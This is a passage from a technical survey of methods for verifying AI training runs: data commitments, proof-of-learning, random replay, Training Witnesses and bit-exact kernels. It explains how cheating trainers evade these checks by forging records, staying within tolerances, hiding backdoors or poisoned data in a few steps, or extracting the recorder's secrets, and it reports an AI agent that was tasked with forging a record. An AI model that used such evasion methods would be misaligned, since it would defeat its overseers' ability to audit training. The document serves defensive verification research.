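The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues also analysed the public checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data.

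On average, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. A 1% sample of the data was enough to see this, and sometimes 0.1% was. The effect was stronger in larger models and faded towards the end of training. By then, the declared data was hard to tell from other data in the smallest Pythia model, but the difference was still clear in the largest.

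The team then simulated false records. When they joined checkpoints from two runs, the weights jumped and the model's memory of earlier data broke off at the join. When they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of an interval's data, the ceiling separated the honest intervals from the altered ones, even at 5%. The ceiling was sometimes slightly below the true share, so it isn't a strict limit.

These tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any replays. For each interval, the verifier computes losses for a 1% sample at two checkpoints, plus two comparison samples of the same size. That amounts to 4% of the examples, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on an example.

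Undeclared additions are much harder to catch because the verifier cannot test the model's memory of texts it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one interval and, in another test, 5% more data in the form of code. The memory test detected neither addition. The weights did move further than in neighbouring intervals, which would give the verifier a reason to replay that interval. But even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, on top of the interval's 490 million or so, whereas a 100,000-word novel has perhaps 130,000. Choi and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

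Su and colleagues later tried the memory test against a trainer that steers a run towards chosen wrong answers, the same kind they had used to show how little benchmarks reveal. They report that this trainer got past the memory test in at least one setting, as it did with the two other earlier methods they compared. The test is therefore weak evidence that a trainer used only the data it declared, but it is still useful for showing that the trainer used most of that data, which matters when a developer claims to have included safety training.

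### Manifests and the choice of batches

A dataset root commits the trainer to a set of records without describing them. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) attach a description to each record before hashing it. The description gives the source, the licence, a hash of the code that cleaned the record, and tags such as "medical" or "safety". A separate manifest sets out which licences and versions of the cleaning code are allowed, how the trainer will draw batches, which weights it will train and with what settings. Before training, the trainer publishes the dataset root and hashes of the initial model and the manifest.

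The manifest can also contain quotas, such as at most 1,000 medical examples per epoch. The trainer adds up the examples from each category over all the batches in an epoch and gives a cryptographic proof that no total exceeds its limit. Akgül and colleagues report no quota violations in their tests, which is expected because their software aborts a run when a violation occurs.

The trainer can draw batches in two ways. Under public sampling, the trainer publishes the seed, and anyone can work out which records belong in each batch and ask for proof that they are in the committed dataset. Under private sampling, the trainer keeps the selection secret but proves that every record came from the committed dataset and that the totals respect the quotas. This suits a company whose data mixture is a trade secret. However, no third party can replay the run, so the verifier depends entirely on the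 proof. The seed also remains hidden, so the verifier cannot find out whether the trainer tried several seeds and kept the best.

Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating between private and public epochs, for instance by making every tenth epoch public. Outsiders could then replay the public epochs, though they would also see the data used in them.

### A true record of bad data

A commitment fixes the bytes of a dataset but does not show that the data is good or lawful. Adding a manifest does not change this, because the trainer writes the descriptions. The trainer can label a pirated textbook as public domain, and the textbook will pass every membership proof and count towards the quota for that label. The commitment does preserve evidence, so if someone later recognises the textbook, the trainer cannot claim that it was never in the dataset.

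Outsiders may not be able to inspect the committed dataset, however. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. The company can prove that its model resulted from training on the dataset it committed to, but this proof doesn't show whether the dataset contains the bank's records. The bank can't simply give its records to an auditor for comparison, because doing so might breach European data protection law.

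In Sharma's scheme, the bank also publishes a commitment to its own records before training. Afterwards, the auditor checks each of the company's records, in committed form, against the bank's commitment and learns only whether the record belongs to the bank's set. In tests on a public dataset of credit-card customers, the check identified every record that came from the bank's set and flagged none of the others. Each record took 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, so a million records would take about 75 minutes and 20 gigabytes.

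The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, and the bank must have published its commitment before it had any reason for suspicion. A record that the company had altered slightly would not match the bank's copy. Sharma also identifies an unsolved problem. The company's commitment has two parts, one for checking the training and one for comparing records with the bank's, and nothing yet proves that both contain the same data. If they differ, the auditor is searching for stolen records in a different dataset from the one the company trained on.

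### When the plan changes

The main practical objection to committing in advance is that large training runs rarely go to plan. When machines fail or the loss suddenly jumps, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some batches or lower the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues' blueprints let researchers postpone the commitment until they have settled on a recipe, but a recipe can still fail halfway through a run.

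A trainer can change the plan during a run by publishing a dated amendment. Suppose the loss jumps at interval 600 of the $1,000 contract, and the trainer returns to the checkpoint after interval 580, drops a few batches and halves the learning rate. Before resuming, it publishes an amendment listing these changes. The verifier then replays intervals up to 580 under the original plan and later ones under the new plan. The 20 abandoned intervals cost the trainer $10, and they should stay in the record so that outsiders can see what happened.

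Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe a ledger that could hold such a history. After each step or checkpoint, the trainer writes an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the test results and a commitment to the weights. It chains the entries together, as the trainer does in the scheme of Liu and Sharma:

hₜ = SHA-256( hₜ₋₁ ∥ entryₜ )

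SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Xu and colleagues state that using it protects the record but does not show that the training took place as recorded.

The dataset root in their ledger covers document identifiers, so it fixes the texts only if the identifiers are themselves hashes of the texts. A chain proves the order of its entries but not their dates, so a trainer could write the whole chain after the run unless the trainer regularly publishes the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control. Xu and colleagues mention posting the final values on a blockchain as a possible extension, but that would date only the end of the run.

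Liu and Sharma's ledger also lets a verifier check whether the trainer used a particular text. When both the model and the training data are open, the ledger is meant to expose texts that the trainer used but didn't declare, as well as declared texts that the trainer left out. When only the weights are open, it is meant to expose only the undeclared texts.

Amending the commitment during training weakens its protection. The trainer writes each amendment knowing the current weights and the results so far, and a verifier may not be able to tell a necessary repair from a change intended to steer the model. Drawing a new public seed with every amendment would at least stop the trainer from choosing the new data order.

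### Data that do not exist yet

The data are harder to fix in advance in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and the trainer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The data for step 1,000 come from the model as updated by step 999, so nobody can hash them before training starts. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

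The trainer can still commit to the procedure that generates the data. It fixes the prompts, the scoring program, the settings for producing answers and the seed. If g stands for this procedure, then

Bᵢ = g(Sᵢ, promptsᵢ, seed)

and each batch follows from the state of the model, just as the next state follows from the batch. A verifier with a checkpoint can generate the answers again and continue from there. This makes a replay more expensive, because the verifier has to repeat the writing and scoring as well as the updates. It is also fragile. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, everything after that word may change too, and an honest run can look false. When the scores come from people or the model searches the live web, the verifier cannot repeat the procedure at all.

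Committing batch by batch avoids having to generate anything again. The trainer saves the model's answers and scores, posts their Merkle root, and only then trains on them. Choi and colleagues describe a version of this for trainers that receive their data in instalments. The trainer derives a new seed from each instalment and uses it to set the order of the records. Each instalment has to be large, because five records have only 120 possible orders and a trainer could try them all.

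The verifier then knows what data the model was trained on, but not where the data came from. The trainer has seen the current weights before it commits to a batch, so it could edit a few answers or add some of its own. To catch this, the verifier has to regenerate a sample of the answers, which raises the same rounding problem as before.

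## Recording the training path and replaying random parts of it

Replaying a sample is also the usual way to check ordinary training. A complete plan specifies what each step should have done, but a verifier still has to compare it with the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the training itself, and on different hardware, rounding differences would accumulate until even an honest rerun ended with different weights. Verifiers therefore repeat short stretches, and how well this protects them depends on how they choose those stretches.

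### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that many later ones build on or react to. It is meant for disputes in which two companies claim to have trained the same model and one of them stole it. It is also meant for owners who spread training over computers they don't control and want to check whether each computer did its work. In both situations, an honest trainer should have a record that a cheat could not produce with less computation than the training took.

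During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps and notes which examples went into each batch, a signature of those examples, and the settings. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it so that a thief cannot claim to have published first. Developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch. In tests on two image classifiers, Jia and colleagues found that a verifier could work with checkpoints that far apart, so the trainer did not have to store extra ones.

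The verifier first runs a statistical test of whether the initial weights look like a draw from the declared random distribution. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as the random starting point. For two classifiers, the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps and one training step, respectively, when both models were still barely better than guessing. If a run starts from an existing model, the trainer also needs a record of that model's earlier training.

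The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each interval and replays the few intervals in each epoch with the largest movement. Jia and colleagues chose the largest because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who has to connect invented weights to stolen ones will probably need a big jump somewhere. An interval passes if the replay ends within a set distance of the recorded weights.

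The verifier also has to see the data for every interval it replays, and over many epochs this adds up. If it replays a share p of each of E epochs, it can expect to see a share 1 − (1 − p)ᴱ of the dataset. With 2% of each of 200 epochs, it can expect to see about 98% of the data, which is a problem for a trainer whose dataset is confidential. If the run goes through the data only once, replaying 2% of it shows the verifier only 2% of the data.

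Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record takes at least as much work as honest training. They considered two ways to forge one, training forwards towards the stolen weights and reconstructing a path backwards from them, and argued that neither saves work.

Zhao and colleagues recount that Zhang and colleagues refuted the claim by constructing false records that passed the check. The verifier chose intervals by applying a fixed, public rule to a record the trainer had written, so the trainer could predict which ones would be checked. The tolerance was also larger than honest rounding required. Fang and colleagues later argued that nobody can prove such a scheme secure against every adversary without solving open problems in learning theory. Zhao and colleagues compare choosing the largest updates to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes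 a target. Any fixed rule for what looks suspicious has this weakness.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

The predictable choice of intervals is the easier fault to fix. As in the schemes described earlier, the trainer commits to every checkpoint before anyone randomly selects the intervals to replay. Every interval is equally likely to be selected, so the trainer gains nothing by making some of them look harmless.

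In the basic version of Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the verifier uses its own secret randomness to choose which intervals to replay. This works if everyone trusts the verifier, but a verifier that wanted to help the trainer could reveal the intervals in advance without anyone else noticing. Su and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, instead use public randomness that appears after the commitment, so anyone can repeat the selection.

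The trainer must also get only one draw per run. Otherwise, it could withdraw its commitment after an unlucky draw and post another. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned one as a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making the random draws after each epoch, which lets the scientist delete the checkpoints that were not drawn. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. But they point out that if the total number of draws is fixed, a scientist who has seen all of them knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Their detection formula therefore holds only if the draws stay hidden until the scientist has committed to everything, which means keeping every checkpoint until the end.

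The verifier can avoid this by deciding separately whether to replay each interval. If each interval in the $1,000 contract has an independent 2% chance of selection, the verifier replays about 20 on average, and no one can use past draws to predict later ones. The number of replays varies from run to run, but the chance of catching a cheat is almost the same as with exactly 20.

Comparing the committed hashes also shows, without any replay, whether each of the 1,000 intervals starts where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to a fuller implementation, but note that without it, a scientist could commit intervals from one run and submit the model from another.

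### What a random draw catches

Suppose the trainer deviates from the plan in b of T intervals, and the verifier replays q different intervals. There are C(T, q) ways to choose q intervals out of T, all equally likely, and C(T − b, q) of them avoid every bad interval. The chance of drawing at least one bad interval is therefore

P = 1 − C(T − b, q) / C(T, q)

This is also the chance of detection, provided that a replay always exposes a bad interval, which depends on the tolerance for rounding differences.

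Suppose ten of the 1,000 intervals in the contract are bad. The trainer escapes detection if all ten are among the 980 that the verifier does not replay. The chance of that is 980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 971/991, or about 82%, so the verifier catches the trainer about 18% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, along with the number of replays that would raise the chance of catching the trainer to 95%.

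| Bad intervals out of 1,000 | Saved by skipping them | Caught with 20 replays | Replays for 95% | Cost of those replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $100 | 98.9% | 14 | $7 |
| 100 | $50 | 88.1% | 29 | $14.50 |
| 10 | $5 | 18.4% | 258 | $129 |
| 1 | $0.50 | 2.0% | 950 | $475 |

Spending $10 on replays will almost certainly catch a trainer that skips a fifth of the work. Reaching the same confidence for a trainer that skips 1% takes about 260 replays, which cost a quarter as much as the training, even though the trainer saves only $5 by skipping. To catch a single bad interval with that confidence, the verifier has to replay nearly the whole run.

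When the bad intervals make up a fixed share of a long run, the number of replays needed hardly depends on the run's length. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the chance that k replays include at least one bad interval as 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the bad share, and also arrive at 29 replays for a share of 10%. A run of a million intervals would need no more. But if the trainer needs only a fixed number of bad intervals, replays are less likely to find them in a longer run.

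Nguyen and colleagues tested the approximation on three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. A dishonest scientist stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the record, and the verifier replayed ten intervals. With 10% of the run fabricated, between 31% and 49% of the cheats passed, depending on the network, compared with the formula's maximum of 35%. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did.

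The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier's draw missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier drew the interval in which real training stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was small enough to fall within the tolerance.

The team also tried a test that doesn't need checkpoints from the scientist. The verifier carries out its own full training run and records statistics for every step, such as the size and spread of the updates. Detectors trained on these statistics then look for anything unusual in the ones the scientist reports. The detectors recognised some kinds of tampering, but when given one fabricated run and one honest run, they picked out the fabricated one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. This kind of detector can't catch a scientist who copies the statistics from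 real training.

#### Shorter intervals

A verifier can improve its odds of catching skipped work, without replaying more training, by dividing the run into shorter intervals. If the parties in the contract use 10,000 intervals, $10 pays for 200 replays, each a tenth as long as before. A trainer that skips 1% of the work now has 100 bad intervals, and the chance of catching it rises from 18% to 87%. But storage also rises, from about 14 terabytes to 140. Su and colleagues used longer intervals instead, saving evidence every 2,000 steps rather than every step, which cut storage for one language model by a factor of 1,996.

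Shorter intervals don't help the verifier catch a change made in a single step. If the verifier replays 2% of the training, it has a 2% chance of replaying that step, however it divides the run.

Random replay is therefore better at catching some kinds of cheating than others. A trainer that wants to save money has to skip a lot of work to save much, and that gets it caught. One that wants to plant a hidden behaviour or add a few forbidden texts may need only a handful of steps, which random replay could miss. Later honest training might weaken such a change, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that. The verifier can also replay some intervals every time, such as the last one, because no later training can weaken a change made there.

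### Training Witnesses

Storage limits how finely a verifier can divide a run because the trainer has to keep every checkpoint until intervals are drawn at random for replay. In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma treat each training step as its own interval and make the draw immediately after it, while the state before the step is still available. Most steps are not drawn, so the trainer can delete the state saved before them.

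They also move the replay to the trainer's own machines, where a recording program runs next to the training code and repeats the drawn steps. The outside verifier receives only the finished record and checks its hashes, signatures and draws. It can do this on one processor core, reading the record as a stream, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

For every step, the program works as follows:

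1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the declared batch.
2. It lets the training step run and records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous entry and a number used only for this run, and turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1. If the result is no higher than the checking rate, which was 0.01 in the tests, it replays the step.
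4. For a replay, it restores the old state and applies the declared update rule to the declared batch. It compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the training step produced.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once.

The trainer cannot predict the draw before the step because the hash includes secret values inside the program, which change after each use. The program recovers the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new weights, so it doesn't need a stored copy. It keeps a temporary copy of the optimizer state in the computer's ordinary memory.

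The declared update rule is a compiled, self-contained version of the trainer's code. The program measures its size and signs it, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset in the code and declare harmless batches.

#### The fingerprint of the weights

Hashing billions of weights after every step would slow training down, so the program compresses them first. It treats the weights as tables of numbers, or matrices, and multiplies each matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns:

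r = θQ

A projection replaces each row of weights with a smaller set of weighted sums, and the program hashes only those sums. The projection matrix Q is built from random numbers, with its columns adjusted to be at right angles to each other and of length one. Anyone who later receives the model can repeat the projection and check whether the model belongs to the record.

Some changes to the weights leave all the sums the same. Take a row of three weights and, ignoring the scaling, record these two sums:

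w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ and 3w₁ + w₂ + w₃

Raising w₁ by 1 changes both sums. Changing any two weights changes at least one sum, because both equations hold only if the two changes are zero. Only a coordinated change to all three weights can leave both sums the same, such as adding 1 to w₁, adding 2 to w₂ and subtracting 5 from w₃.

Liu and Sharma prove more generally that, with ℓ random sums per row, any change the projection misses must alter at least ℓ + 1 weights in every row it touches. This is because any ℓ rows of a random Q are, with probability one, linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. Step 4 compares one randomly chosen weight to catch changes that the projection misses, and this works better the more weights those changes involve.

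The program uses a different fingerprint for the optimizer state, since nobody has to recompute that fingerprint later from a released model. It mixes the state's numbers with fresh random values in several rounds, and two different states have at most a one-in-two chance of agreeing in each round. After 30 rounds, a false state would have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching.

#### The soundness theorem

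The theorem has two parts. If at least k steps in a record break the declared update rule, the verifier accepts the record with probability at most eᵏ, where e is the highest chance that a single bad step escapes detection. If every step is valid but the released model is not in the record, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability.

The program records every step but replays only 1% of them. It always catches a bad step that changes the optimizer state or the projected weights if it replays that step, so e, the chance that one such step escapes, is 0.99. The chance that 100 such steps all escape is 37%, and for 299 steps it is less than 5%. The arithmetic is the same as in the contract.

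The guarantee is much weaker for a change designed to leave the projection unchanged. Suppose a model has two billion weights in rows of 2,048, and the program records sums for 1% of each row's length, rounded up to 21. A change to as few as 22 weights in one row could leave those sums unchanged. The replay compares only one of the two billion weights exactly, so with the 1% checking rate, the chance of catching this step is roughly one in nine billion. The theorem has to cover this worst case, so at that scale its bound guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which real chips don't perform. The case for the projection therefore rests mainly on experiments.

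#### Searching the record for a text

To make the record searchable, the program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch. The hash treats the tokens as digits of one long number and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Hashing is fast because the program reuses most of the calculation when it moves one token along to the next run.

An inclusion query checks whether the trainer used a certain text. For example, a benchmark's author can hash the test questions in the same way and look for matches without seeing the rest of the training data. An exclusion query checks that a text was absent, such as one the trainer promised to withhold. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard for such records stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one.

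Both queries cover only exact text of at least L tokens, so they miss paraphrases. The exclusion query also depends on which steps are drawn for replay. A text may be absent from the record because the trainer never used it, or because the trainer declared a different batch for the step that used it. If the trainer made such a false declaration for a single step, the replay would expose it only 1% of the time.

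#### Tests

Liu and Sharma first tested how well the system detects false batches. They replaced, added or removed sequences in training and checked 1% of the steps. The system caught the changes almost every time at the rates that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. For comparison, they also ran Choi and colleagues' memory test, which did not reliably catch added data.

However, they spread the false sequences evenly over the run, which makes many steps invalid and gives the random draw many chances to include one. They cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, whose title states that poisoning attacks on language models need a near-constant number of poisoned samples. If so, the samples could fit into a smaller share of the steps as runs get longer, and detection might no longer be near-certain.

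They tested the projection on a finished model with 100 million parameters. They tried to change its answers on selected sequences while keeping its other answers and the projection the same, and even restricted the changes to directions that in theory do not affect the projection. The projection still detected every altered model they report. In a separate test that changed single components of the model, some changes went undetected, but these had almost no effect on its output. The results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and from attacks that the projection's designers thought of.

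The speed tests covered models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. Recording made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory for a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two graphics processors. At that rate, the trainer in the $1,000 contract would pay up to $95 on top of its $500. Most of the overhead comes from copying the optimizer state and writing the record. The overhead is lowest when training is split across processors, because the system can copy while they wait for each other. In a short trial, the losses were identical with and without the recording program, so it did not alter the training.

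#### Trusting the recording program

All of this relies on a program running on a machine the trainer controls. The trainer may be malicious and also controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer still cannot imitate the attesting part of the program, copy its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption and support it by hiding the program's secrets in deliberately obscured code, a technique known as white-box cryptography.

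A trainer that extracted the secrets could predict the draws and sign records of training that never happened. The outside verifier would have no checkpoints of its own to compare with those records. In schemes where the verifier does the replay, the trainer must at least produce checkpoints that pass a check run on someone else's computer.

The soundness theorem avoids this assumption by requiring a cryptographic proof that the attesting program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma left these proofs out of the version they timed because of the overhead, so the theorem and the 1.19 figure apply to different versions of the system.

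There is little evidence that the obscured code is secure. Liu and Sharma gave the program to a coding agent based on the AI model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. Liu and Sharma did not carry out a full professional security audit and do not claim the program is exhaustively secure.

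## Telling honest numerical differences from deviations

When a verifier replays an interval, the result rarely matches the trainer's checkpoint exactly, even if both followed the plan. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after almost every operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

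Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounding to 16 bits. Adding them in one order gives 23.390625, and adding them in another gives 23.375. A training step contains billions of additions, and the next step starts from their results.

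The order of additions depends on the hardware and the software. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many processing units and combines the partial sums, so a GPU with more units may divide it differently. The order can also change when the trainer spreads a model over four GPUs instead of two, or when the software uses a different kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the GPU. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of numerical differences. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

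Most of these differences are repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA GPUs running trained language models are deterministic unless the software uses atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they arrive. A verifier with the same type of GPU and the same software can therefore hope to reproduce the results exactly, but one with different equipment usually cannot.

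The differences can be large when training uses low-precision arithmetic. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit arithmetic for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and again on an NVIDIA one, with the same starting state and batches. When each run used the vendor's own matrix multiplication kernels, the losses on web text differed by 0.75% at the median step and 13% at the worst. The gap is smaller at higher precision. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs ended with weights about 1.1 apart, compared with about 133 for runs that saw the data in a different order.

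### How much difference to excuse

A verifier who can't expect an exact match has to choose a tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, honest trainers fail, and the risk grows with every interval checked. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of honest intervals, an honest trainer in the $1,000 contract, with 20 replays, would fail with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To bring that below 1%, the test can wrongly reject at most about one honest interval in 2,000.

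If the tolerance is too loose, a trainer can make a deliberate change without exceeding it. Su and colleagues measured this for a simple distance test, their version of the check in proof-of-learning. The test accepts a training interval if the replayed and recorded weights are no further apart than the most distant pair of honest replays. The trainer knew this limit, stayed within it and tried to change 100 chosen predictions in each of three models. The table gives the share of those predictions it changed.

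| Steps per interval | Qwen3-4B (language model) | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Long intervals make this worse because honest rounding differences build up over more steps, so the tolerance has to be larger. Short intervals allow a tighter tolerance but need more storage. For ResNet-152, the tolerance was too loose even with an interval of one step.

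### Copying the trainer's rounding

If the trainer and verifier can remove the honest differences, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues did this for different types of GPU by having the trainer compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the finished model needs, and round the result to 32 bits before going on. If the 64-bit results from two GPUs differ only in the last few digits, they will usually round to the same 32-bit number.

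Slightly different results from the trainer's and verifier's GPUs sometimes round to different values. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the verifier's becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded each value up or down, and the verifier rounds in the same direction. But this would cause an error if the trainer got 2.9999 and the verifier got 3.0001, because rounding both up would give 3 and 4. For values this close to a number the format can represent, the trainer logs "ignore" and the verifier rounds as usual.

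Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Every pairing of trainer and verifier produced identical weights with the log, but the runs diverged without it, even with the extra digits.

If honest runs produce identical weights, the two sides can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. When both have hashed every checkpoint and their last hashes differ, a binary search can find the first interval on which they disagree, taking about ten comparisons for 1,000 intervals.

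The main overhead is storing the log. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so it logged every value. The compressed log for one step of ResNet-50 took up 96 megabytes, about as much as the model's weights, and the logs for the full 100-epoch run total roughly 7.5 terabytes. Rounding and logging also made the trainer's steps 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the verifier's 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

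The log also gives the trainer some influence over the result. A trainer that knew which GPU the verifier would use could choose whether a few values round up or down. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because every model the trainer could produce this way still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

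### Reproducible kernels

More recent systems change the kernels instead, so that nobody needs a log. This is easiest when the verifier has the same equipment as the trainer. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used deterministic kernels to fine-tune models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then replayed 2,100 steps and found that every bit matched. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 13.4% longer on texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer on texts of 2,048, almost entirely because of the kernels. The verifier needed the same type of GPU and the same software, which may be hard to find a few years after the run.

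Much of the work on fixing the order of sums began with running models rather than training them. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels whose results don't depend on how many requests the GPU handles at once. Rhyner and colleagues report that these kernels take 1.6 to 2.1 times the usual running time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that give identical results for a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU and run at 1.17 to 3.1 times the speed of the best earlier method.

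Large developers have begun to train deterministically too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software behind DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. An outsider would still need the data, the checkpoints and suitable hardware to make use of that determinism.

#### One order for every chip

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to check the team's model on whatever computer they owned. They made every chip add in the same order, round the same way and replace tiny numbers with zero as Apple's GPUs do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the data doesn't depend on how many machines take part. A laptop can then repeat one step of a 48-GPU run by doing each GPU's share in turn.

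They used this system to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the state after every step. Without the hashing, training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, depending on the number of machines. The run took 27.8 days of computing, but would have taken about four days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for standard software on the same machines. To save time, they used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, and the model's loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit comparison run.

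Donaghy and colleagues say that a bit-for-bit check guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only of the steps somebody has replayed. They rely on many volunteers to cover all 80,957 steps of the run between them.

#### Sums that need no rounding

Rhyner and colleagues make the order of addition irrelevant by adding without rounding. If the machine in the first example kept four digits instead of three, both orders would give 1,008. Numbers in 4-bit formats are so coarse that a GPU's 32-bit total can often hold the exact sum of their products. Their software checks whether a given sum is guaranteed to be exact. If so, it keeps the GPU's fast result, and if not, it recalculates the sum with more bits. For some operations it goes straight to the exact calculation, because the check would rarely succeed.

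With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model went through identical states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for all 200 steps. Its states also stayed the same when the number of GPUs changed during a run. At the larger input sizes, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary 4-bit kernels, but no longer than in 16-bit training. At the smaller sizes, they took up to 77.3% longer than with ordinary 4-bit kernels.

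The costs in the following table come from different baselines, so they give only a rough comparison.

| System | Equipment on which the bits match | Largest training test | Training time, ordinary = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three NVIDIA GPU types | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 |
| Xia and colleagues | Same GPU type and software | 14 billion parameters, 300 steps of fine-tuning | 1.13–1.50 (7-billion-parameter model) |
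| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 1.61 billion parameters, full training run | 5.2–6.8 |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, one to four at a time | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | 1.12–1.61 (larger inputs) |

Exact kernels also help with reinforcement learning, where the verifier may have to regenerate the model's answers. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 questions one at a time on one GPU, and then in groups of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers stayed the same with their kernels, while none did with ordinary 4-bit kernels.

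Exact replay is the stronger check where it is available. Xia and colleagues argue that any tolerance lets a trainer accumulate small hidden shifts, and the results for the distance test support this. But exact replay requires the trainer to use slower kernels for the whole run, including the parts nobody will replay. It also can't distinguish a cheat from an honest trainer whose faulty memory chip flipped one bit.

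### A boundary measured from honest replays

Su and colleagues' protocol, OVIG, lets the trainer keep its usual kernels and is meant to describe honest differences more precisely than a single distance can. It compares gradients. A gradient contains one number for each trainable weight, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights, so Su and colleagues expect it to be easier to see in the gradients.

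The verifier replays an interval to get its own final weights. It then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own weights and one at the weights the trainer committed to. Subtracting one from the other gives possibly millions of differences. The verifier finds the values at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, once for the absolute differences and once for the differences relative to the size of the gradients.

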